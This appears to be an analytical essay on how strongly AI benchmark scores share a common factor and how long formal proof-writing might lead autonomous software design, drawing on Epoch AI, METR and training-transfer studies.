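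Agent tasks might correlate less than question-answering because they require more from a model, such as recovering from its own mistakes. *Messier* seems to support this, but its results come from many sources with different scaffolds, which adds noise. In Zhu's data, where one firm ran all the tests and no scores were missing, the work-like tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the agent format itself lowers the correlations only a little.

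### Proofs and open-ended design

Hardly any of these test sets include the two skills that determine the lead time. The 30 benchmarks in *Messier* include eight on programming and several on mathematics, but none requires a proof that a proof assistant accepts, and neither do any of the six tests in *AI Cartography*. No published study seems to correlate scores on machine-checked proofs or open-ended software design with a broad set of other tests.

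Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) gives models 100 theorems from advanced university mathematics, already stated in Lean, and counts the proofs that Lean accepts. Epoch AI republishes the scores alongside those of its other benchmarks, so somebody could calculate how strongly proof-writing correlates with other capabilities. The correlations would be hard to interpret, however, because eight of the 54 systems had scored 99% or 100% by late October 2026, which leaves almost no variation among the best models.

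Low ProofBench scores are ambiguous too, because a model has 40 turns to submit a proof and many never do. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% even though nearly every proof it submitted was correct. A correlation between ProofBench and agent tests might therefore come partly from the ability to finish within a limit. The leaderboard suggests that proof-writing goes with general ability, since seven of the top eight systems are general-purpose language models and the other is a specialised prover. But those seven may rank high partly because their developers trained them heavily on Lean.

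Few benchmarks come close to testing software design. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test with three versions in *Messier*, tests whether a model can fix bugs in an existing program. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) was designed to fill part of this gap by having models build complete web applications. It reviewed earlier coding benchmarks and found none that required this. Choosing what to build is harder to test, because a benchmark normally has to set the task. Maintaining a program for years is also hard to test.

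Creative work is the open-ended skill closest to software design that has been studied with factor analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, so open-ended tasks may share something that reasoning tests don't measure. But one of the six domains is storytelling, and a model that writes good stories may still be bad at deciding how to divide a large program into parts.

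## What produces the common factor in AI scores?

A strong common factor in benchmark scores could mean that AI skills share a cause, or only that the same companies keep improving all of them. Greg Burnham describes both possibilities in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all.

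AI capabilities have arrived both separately and together in the past. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look almost the same either way. In the earlier example, a general ability with a variance of 3 and a test-specific factor with a variance of 1 made any two tests correlate at 0.75. Suppose instead that there is no general ability, and a model's score on a test depends only on how much its developer spent on that skill. Developers with larger budgets spend more on every skill. If the total budget contributes a variance of 3 to the spending on each skill, and the developer's interest in that particular skill contributes 1, the tests again correlate at 0.75. No analysis of the scores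 alone could distinguish a general ability from the effect of the budget.

If a developer worked only on software agents, its models would still get better at proofs in the deep world, but their proof-writing would stall in the contingent world. In the contingent world, the lead time between reliable proof-writing and autonomous software design would depend largely on what developers chose to fund.

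### A component that tracks Claude

Burnham looked for evidence of separate abilities in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. He kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first principal component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (coding), and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics).

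A much weaker second component gave positive weights to agent tasks and negative ones to vision and advanced mathematics.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
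| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicts physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Burnham thinks this is because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a separate investment in it.

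Advanced mathematics and agent work are the closest measures in these data to proof-writing and software design. If a developer can make one improve faster than the other by choosing what to work on, they don't rise together automatically. But the models that stood out were better at agent work than at mathematics, relative to their general level, which is the opposite of what would help proof-writing come first. Developers who favour software could shorten proof-writing's lead or even reverse it.

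Burnham counts the component as only a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and there are good reasons for caution. It was barely larger than the second component of random data of the same shape. Some of its weights also had to be negative whatever the skills were like, because the first component's weights were all positive and the products of the two components' weights on each test must add up to zero. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, came near the bottom too, presumably because it was poor at agent tasks rather than good at research mathematics. SWE-bench Verified isn't among the seven tests, so the component separates mathematics from operating a computer more clearly than from writing software.

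Developers' spending may be better evidence of whether a single ability produces the common factor. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high marks. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people who build or use such tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a good replica of a complex program such as Slack can cost about $300,000. In September 2025 a news site reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these training environments in a year. If a single ability determined performance on every task, developers would have little reason to buy separate practice in spreadsheets, expense reports and sales software. One founder said mathematics tasks were easy to create, but training on them didn't transfer as well to other capabilities.

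Burnham points out that this spending is also compatible with excellent transfer. Perhaps a model needs highly varied training to develop a general ability, and spreadsheets are just part of that variety.

He suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they can't have practised, and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. The visual puzzles of Haznitrama and colleagues come close to this, and their correlation of 0.09 with standard benchmarks favours the contingent world. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Outsiders also don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. And tests on which the best models do badly probably attract more attention, which would make transfer look worse than it is.

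### Removing the time trend

Newer models do better on nearly every test, and this alone would make unrelated tests correlate. Krakauer's 90% figure for the first component came from 19 models and five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond. To try to remove the effect of release date, he fitted a straight line to each test's scores by date. The date accounted for 47% of the variation in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. He then subtracted the line, which left how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its date.

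All ten correlations between these remainders were positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of their variance. So release date does not explain most of the common factor. Some models also tend to score higher across the tests than others released in the same month, as they would in either world, because some models are larger and some developers are richer. If a general ability has risen over the years, subtracting the trend line also removes part of that ability.

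Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately. GPQA Diamond was left out of this comparison, leaving four tests.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

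In his interpretation, the factor was strongest while every developer was building larger models and training them on more data. It weakened when they began to specialise, with extra training on code, long chains of reasoning and tool use. This would suggest that the factor is contingent on how developers choose to train their models.

Krakauer's 64% is not evidence for a common factor, because four models taking unrelated tests would give a similar result. If thousands of models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 25% of the variance. With only four models, chance correlations are large enough that it would explain about 60% on average, and the second component about a third. Krakauer found 64% and about 35%. He accepts that four models are too few for a significance test and calls the result descriptive.

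Krakauer is more confident about the earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, but that also depends on very few models. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven models has an interval from −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging over six pairs of tests helps only a little, because all six use the same few models. The 80% period was also shorter, at about six months compared with 13 for the 92% period, and a shorter period usually covers a narrower range of ability, which lowers correlations. He found no statistically significant second factor in any of the seven analyses with enough models to test for one.

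Krakauer then subtracted the first component to see what structure remained among the five tests. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which he calls a reasoning pair, still correlated at 0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval, which he calls an execution pair, correlated at 0.53. Most of the other correlations were negative, down to −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He takes the negative values to mean that models gain one kind of skill at the expense of another.

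Much of this follows from arithmetic, because the first component weighted the five tests almost equally. After the subtraction, each model's five remainders therefore add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above the line on some tests has to be below it on others. With k tests, this forces the average correlation to about −1/(k − 1). For five tests that is −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

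The positive correlations are more interesting because they go against this pull. But they describe only the 10% of the variance that the first component missed, and they may reflect how difficult the tests are more than which skills they measure. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than MATH and GPQA Diamond, so the best models approached full marks on the easier two while still having room to improve on the harder two. The correlation for the reasoning pair was also unstable, falling from 0.92 in the 2023–24 period to 0.13 in the next.

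The pairs don't separate mathematics from software. Each pair contains a mathematics test, and the only programming test involves writing short functions, which is very different from deciding how to build a system.

### Size, shared data and contamination

The common factor might measure general ability, or it might only measure how large a model is. Kearns checked this on 19 reasoning tasks, using open models whose number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) is public. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Removing the part of each score that size could predict reduced this correlation to 0.48 and the first component's share of the variance from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore contributes to the correlation, but most of it remains after adjusting for size.

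Kearns goes further and argues that factor analysis of AI scores tends to produce a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. A revised analysis that included size instead produced three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

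However, the revision rescaled the scores as well as accounting for size. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the same gain in ability moves a score less near either end, and Kearns rescaled them to correct for this. Rescaling without accounting for size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so it was rescaling, rather than accounting for size, that broke up the dominant factor. Other studies may have found a more dominant factor because they used raw percentages. The improvement Kearns reported in predicting unfamiliar tasks was also not statistically significant.

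Differences in model size can hide specialisation as well as create a common factor. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that MATH and MuSR, an informal reasoning test, correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to size. They warn that the negative correlation is particular to that group, so it doesn't show a general trade-off between mathematics and informal reasoning.

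The programming results suggest that coding involves several distinct skills. Across 153 models and the 1,140 practical programming tasks in BigCodeBench, the first component explained only 16.5% of the variation in which tasks each model passed. Noise in single-task results lowers that figure, but eight or nine components were still larger than chance would produce. A model's average coding score could therefore rise without much improvement in the abilities that software design requires.

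Shared training data is another candidate. Krakauer notes that all these models learned from overlapping collections of internet text. The overlap alone can't create correlations, because something every model shares can't explain why some do better than others. But the text mixes many subjects, so a developer who trains a larger model on more web pages adds mathematics, code and history at the same time, whether or not these skills have anything else in common.

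Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and they tune the models accordingly. Sometimes the test questions get into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted models' scores, as one might expect if the models had partly memorised the originals. The effect on the common factor depends on how many benchmarks are contaminated. If one developer's training data contains the answers to many benchmarks, all of its scores rise and the factor looks stronger. If the answers to only one benchmark leak, scores on that benchmark correlate less with scores on the others and the factor looks weaker.

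### Training one skill and testing another

Researchers can test directly whether skills are linked by training a model on one and testing it on another. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized open model, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Two others learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, one from long solutions and the other from short ones.

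| | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Reasoning about plans (ACPBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.4% | 29.7% | 10.7% | 69.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 40.6% | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| Imitating long solutions | 85.0% | 21.9% | 68.6% | 42.3% |
| Imitating short solutions | 77.2% | 23.5% | 69.3% | 41.4% |

Whether the skills moved together depended on the training method, so neither world fits these results in its pure form. Mathematics problems raised the programming score by 11 points, which should not happen in the contingent world. A copy that gained 25 points in mathematics by imitation lost 8 in programming, which should not happen in the deep world. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer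 their gains to other areas.

The huge rise on ACPBench is weaker evidence of transfer to agent work than it appears, because the model answers questions about plans instead of carrying them out. The starting score was also so low that the model may have had trouble giving answers in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much answer format can matter. After a model was trained to find formal counterexamples to false theorems, its score on ordinary competition mathematics rose from 13% to 65%. Most of the rise came in an imitation stage, which taught the model the answer format, and only the last 10 points came from reinforcement learning.

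Even the gain in programming may not come from learning mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers gave small models reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model judging the answers. The small models did nearly as well in mathematics and programming as models that had practised mathematics. One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has from its original training, and that many kinds of practice can do this. If so, we can infer little from these experiments about skills the original model lacks.

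The amount of transfer also varies with the subject and the direction. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on 1,000 questions from one of six domains at a time. Training on tables raised scores on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics, which was among the domains that transferred least, raised them by 5.0. Training on a random mixture of all six domains produced higher scores on every target than training on any one domain.

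In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics improved their choices in programming, but training on programming helped little in mathematics, possibly because software tests mark answers less reliably. *Ask to Distill* (2026) reports gains in both directions when one model learned from another's feedback, but its experiments don't isolate the cause. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

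Transfer between different kinds of long tasks may be more relevant to software design. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) mention that their group had earlier raised a model's score on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3% by training it on non-software office tasks. In their main experiment, they trained a much larger model on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried, including SWE-Marathon, whose tasks require hours of work to build complete systems.

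On SWE-Marathon the model went from 1 success in 20 to 5, which could be chance, but the combined improvement across the benchmarks was statistically significant. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks, so they have an interest in showing that such tasks help. They think the model learned how to finish work more than it learned new things about programming. In the failures they studied, the original model had usually done most of the job, then missed a requirement or broken something that used to work. Better habits for finishing work would help with long proofs as well as software.

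In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models by rewarding them for programs that an automatic verifier could prove correct against a given specification. On problems kept out of training, the share of programs with accepted proofs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The models also improved with Verus, a verifier for the language Rust that had not been used in training.

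When the model also had to fix the original problem in a real Python project, the share of its fixes that passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. This is the most direct sign that training with proofs can improve ordinary software work. But the models practised writing the programs as well as the proofs, so the programming practice may account for much of the gain.

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can also gain one of the two kinds of skill while losing the other. It studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which its developers made by training a general model, Qwen3-32B, on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Given 32 attempts per problem, the general model proved 14% of a set of competition problems in Lean, and Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 84%. On a standard test of calling software functions, however, accuracy fell from 89.4%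 to almost nothing after the training, and the model could hardly use a tool even when the instructions told it to.

Chung and colleagues then trained the prover on just 100 examples in which a model searched Lean's mathematical library before writing a proof. Its accuracy on the function-calling test rose back to 83.8%, even though none of the examples involved the general-purpose functions in that test, so the proof training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Calling functions correctly is only a small part of software design, but combining that skill with proof-writing in one model took very little extra data.

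## Do correlated skills have to arrive at the same time?

Correlated skills don't have to arrive at the same time. Even if a single number determined every AI score exactly, skills could arrive years apart, because some tasks require a higher number than others. Correlations don't measure how hard each task is. For the same reason, the correlations between IQ subtests didn't predict that scores would rise more on some subtests than on others during the Flynn effect.

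### One number for capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each AI model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, D. They predicted a model's score from the difference:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near 0%, a model at it scores 50%, and a model far above it scores near 100%. Each benchmark also has its own slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise in between.

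Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to put everything on one scale. The zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The formula contains no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

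The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula with more data. It currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

If every slope is positive, a model with a higher C has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The models' predicted ranking is therefore the same on every benchmark, with a rank correlation of 1, however much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Real scores are noisier, but the effect of difficulty is still clear. GPT-5 mini, at 142 points, scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder.

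Timing also depends on how steeply scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, so models should reach 50% on both at the same time. But going from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, models would reach 80% on ARC-AGI about nine months earlier than on WeirdML.

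### A worked lead time

As an invented example, suppose the best model's capability starts at zero and rises by 2 units a year. Suppose also that software proofs have a difficulty of 4, autonomous software design has a difficulty of 7, and both slopes are 1. We can then use the formula to calculate when each skill would arrive.

| Years from the start | Capability | Success at proofs | Success at design |
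|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 88% | 27% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 98% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.8% | 95% |

Proofs reach 50% after 2.0 years and design after 3.5, so proofs lead by 1.5 years. The two skills share a single cause here, and all models rank in the same order on both. This common factor is already as strong as it can be, so evidence of a stronger one could not shorten the gap.

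A success rate of 50% is hardly reliable, though. If capability rises by r units a year, a task reaches a success rate of p at

t = (D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α) / r

The lead time depends on the success rate each skill needs. For a success rate of 95%, the logarithm is 2.94, so proofs reach 95% after (4 + 2.94)/2, or 3.47 years, just as design reaches 50%. Someone who relies on AI proofs only at 95%, but worries about unsupervised design once it works half the time, therefore has no lead time. If both skills need 95%, the lead time is again 1.5 years. If proofs need only 50%, because a checker rejects the failures, and design needs 95%, the lead time is 3 years.

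Unequal slopes can also change which skill arrives first. A benchmark has a shallow slope when its tasks vary a lot in difficulty, which may well be true of proofs about software. With a slope of 0.5 for proofs and 1 for design, proofs still reach 50% a year and a half before design, but both skills reach 95% at almost the same time, after about 5 years, and design reaches 99% first.

If capability rises by 4 units a year instead of 2, everything in the table arrives in half the time, and the 1.5-year lead shrinks to nine months. The common factor makes the order of arrival predictable, at least when the slopes are similar. The lead time, however, depends on the gap in difficulty, the reliability each skill needs, and the speed of progress.

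Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A 10-point gap in difficulty would take 20 months to cross at the slower pace and about nine at the faster one. Ho and colleagues also found that progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method detected a speedup in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Faster progress shortens the time between reliable proof-writing and autonomous software design only if it happens after the first arrives and before the second, because an earlier burst brings both skills forward equally.

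These conversions assume that a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property, though degrees Celsius do. If Lewis is right, a future gap of 10 points could take much more or less time to cross than a past one, which would make forecasts of the lead time less reliable. The basic argument would still hold, because it depends only on one task being harder than the other, and we can measure past lead times from calendar dates.

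### Training for one skill

In the formula so far, developers can only raise general capability. Adding a term S for a particular skill allows for targeted training:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C + S − D)))

S is how much better a model is at the skill than you would expect from its general capability. Raising S by one unit has the same effect on the score as making the task one unit easier. The table shows how the worked example changes if developers give one skill extra training from the start.

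| Extra training | Proofs reach 50% | Design reaches 50% | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 unit for proofs | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 unit for design | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 4 units for design | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | −0.5 years |

Developers can therefore lengthen, shorten or reverse the lead time. Reversing it this way takes a lot of specialisation, since S for design has to exceed S for proofs by more than the 3-unit gap in difficulty. It takes less if the gains from specialised training accumulate. For example, if work on design adds 2 units a year on top of the general trend, design reaches 50% after 1.75 years, three months before proofs.

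The lead time also depends on the best model for each skill, and these can be different models. If one company adds a unit for proofs and another adds a unit for design, both skills arrive half a year sooner, so the lead time is still 1.5 years.

The scores that Ho and colleagues' formula predicted badly show weak signs of the specialisation that Burnham found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

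Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In an example from its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 points overall. At a rise of 14 points a year, its mathematics is about four months ahead of its general level. The indices can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software, because Epoch AI rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

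Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does suggest that progress has sped up more in some skills than in others. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. All three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML also tests programming, but it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

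If progress did not also speed up on tasks that are hard to check, the faster progress since 2024 has widened the gap between those tasks and checkable ones. Proof-writing is checkable, but only some parts of software design are.

### Differences between domains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a more concrete measure of a task's difficulty: how long the task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits the same S-shaped curve, with D equal to the logarithm of the human time.

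*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) compares time horizons across nine existing benchmarks. Its results describe the best models of early 2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken, but the differences between domains are still informative.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
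| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons but grew at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate. Because the growth rates were similar, the delay stayed about the same. The self-driving horizon grew more slowly, so it fell further behind every year. Software design could likewise follow proof-writing after a fixed delay, or it could improve more slowly, in which case proof-writing's lead would be longer for harder tasks.

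The computer-use figure is among the less certain ones. METR had only overall scores for the desktop benchmark OSWorld and had to assume a slope. The benchmark's creators also traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so part of the two-year delay may have come from a clumsy interface.

Mathematics and software were in the same group, which is some evidence against a long gap between them. But the mathematics tests required final answers, not machine-checked proofs, and the software tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. Both findings suggest that autonomous design is harder than the software tasks in the comparison.

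METR's figures also show how long reliability might take. On its original software tasks, the slope averaged about 0.6 per doubling of task length. At that slope, a model's 95% horizon is about 4.9 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, or one thirtieth as long. If horizons double every four months, AI takes about 20 months to get from 50% to 95% success on tasks of a given length. The worked example's delay of about a year and a half between 50% and 95% is therefore realistic, and nearly as long as the delay between software and computer use. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

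All of this uses the time a task takes people as a measure of its difficulty for AI, but the two don't rise together evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 software tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. Getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than getting from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder test of computer use, found that agents take more steps on tasks that take people longer, but often fail even on tasks people find easy, because they have trouble with what is on the screen.

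The choice of human testers also affects the measured time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals nearly five months of progress. If the testers who wrote the proofs were that much slower than those who did the design work, AI could appear to be five months ahead in proofs when it had no lead.

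### Later measurements

More recent estimates of growth rates are fairly similar in domains close to software. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results at the same success rate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the cybersecurity trend. They completed AISI's longest tasks almost every time, so the test can no longer measure how far above the trend they are.

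In November 2026, METR extended its tests to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This task is closer to autonomous software design than most coding tests are, because a model has to decide what is worth building.

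This result supports a gap between checkable work and open-ended design, but it can't show how long the gap is, because very different levels of ability produce almost the same score near the bottom of the S-shaped curve. In the worked example, design succeeds 5% of the time when it is 1.5 years from reaching a 50% success rate, and 0.1% of the time when it is 3.5 years away. In either case, 20 attempts could easily produce no successes. Ho and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their formula, which probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which every model does badly.

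### A gap too short to use

A real lead time may still be too short to be useful. If capability in the worked example rose by 8 units a year instead of 2, the lead would be four and a half months. If the two difficulties were 4 and 4.5 instead of 4 and 7, the lead would be three months at the original speed and about three weeks at the faster one. The abstract specification of seL4 alone took about four person-months, so a three-week lead would be of little help to anyone hoping to verify important software in time.

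Recent progress has been fast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best horizon was then about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, which is a doubling every two months. At that speed, the two-year delay between software and computer use would last only about a year. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so two months is a rough figure. AI might also speed up AI research. Newsroom America mentions an earlier METR study that found AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, which would halve any gap if the effect extended to every skill.

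The weak point in this reply is that faster progress shortens the lead time only if software design speeds up too. The clearest evidence of acceleration comes from mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark. If open-ended design lags behind those tasks, faster progress could bring proofs forward more than design. The argument that the two skills are similarly difficult is harder to answer, because these indices, like the test sets behind the correlations, lack a good measure of either skill.

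Progress also comes in jumps as new models are released, not smoothly as the worked example assumes. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, 158.6. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. If proofs had a difficulty of 159 and design a difficulty of 161, both would have passed 50% with that release, and the public would have had no lead time.

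## Why might proof-writing get ahead of software design?

A computer can check a proof completely, often in under a second, and developers can train models on the results. They have no comparable way to check a software design. This difference could put proof-writing ahead even if both skills depend on the same general ability.

### Learning from the checker

The training is a loop:

1. The model proposes a proof of a given statement.
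2. The checker accepts or rejects it.
3. If the checker accepts the proof, training makes the model more likely to take the same steps in similar situations.
4. The developers, or another model, supply new statements, and the loop starts again.

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025). DeepMind first trained a network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The reinforcement learning that followed needed far more statements than people had ever written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. On a sample of Olympiad problems, only 60% of its translations were correct. The errors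 mattered little for training, because a wrong translation is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

For each attempt, the system picked a statement and chose at random whether to prove or disprove it. AlphaProof then searched through possible steps, and Lean returned the goals that remained after each one. Only successful proofs and disproofs went into the training data. The system more often picked statements that AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not others, and it allowed a longer search after failures. This loop used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation used another 100,000.

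For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof ran the loop again, practising on hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem. On held-out problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, this raised the share it proved from 39% to 56%. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, spending two to three days on each one it solved this way.

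The loop also works for programs. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model writes code and its proof, a verifier checks both against a specification, and the system uses the results to propose new specifications.

### Proofs about real code

By October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues had built a theorem prover, EasyProver, around a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no extra training (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). The model can start copies of itself to work on intermediate facts, and each copy returns only what it proved. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. EasyProver proved 669 of 672 Putnam problems. It also settled 597 of 600 statements about industrial code and all 189 tasks in VERINA, a test of verified programming, by proving each statement or its negation.

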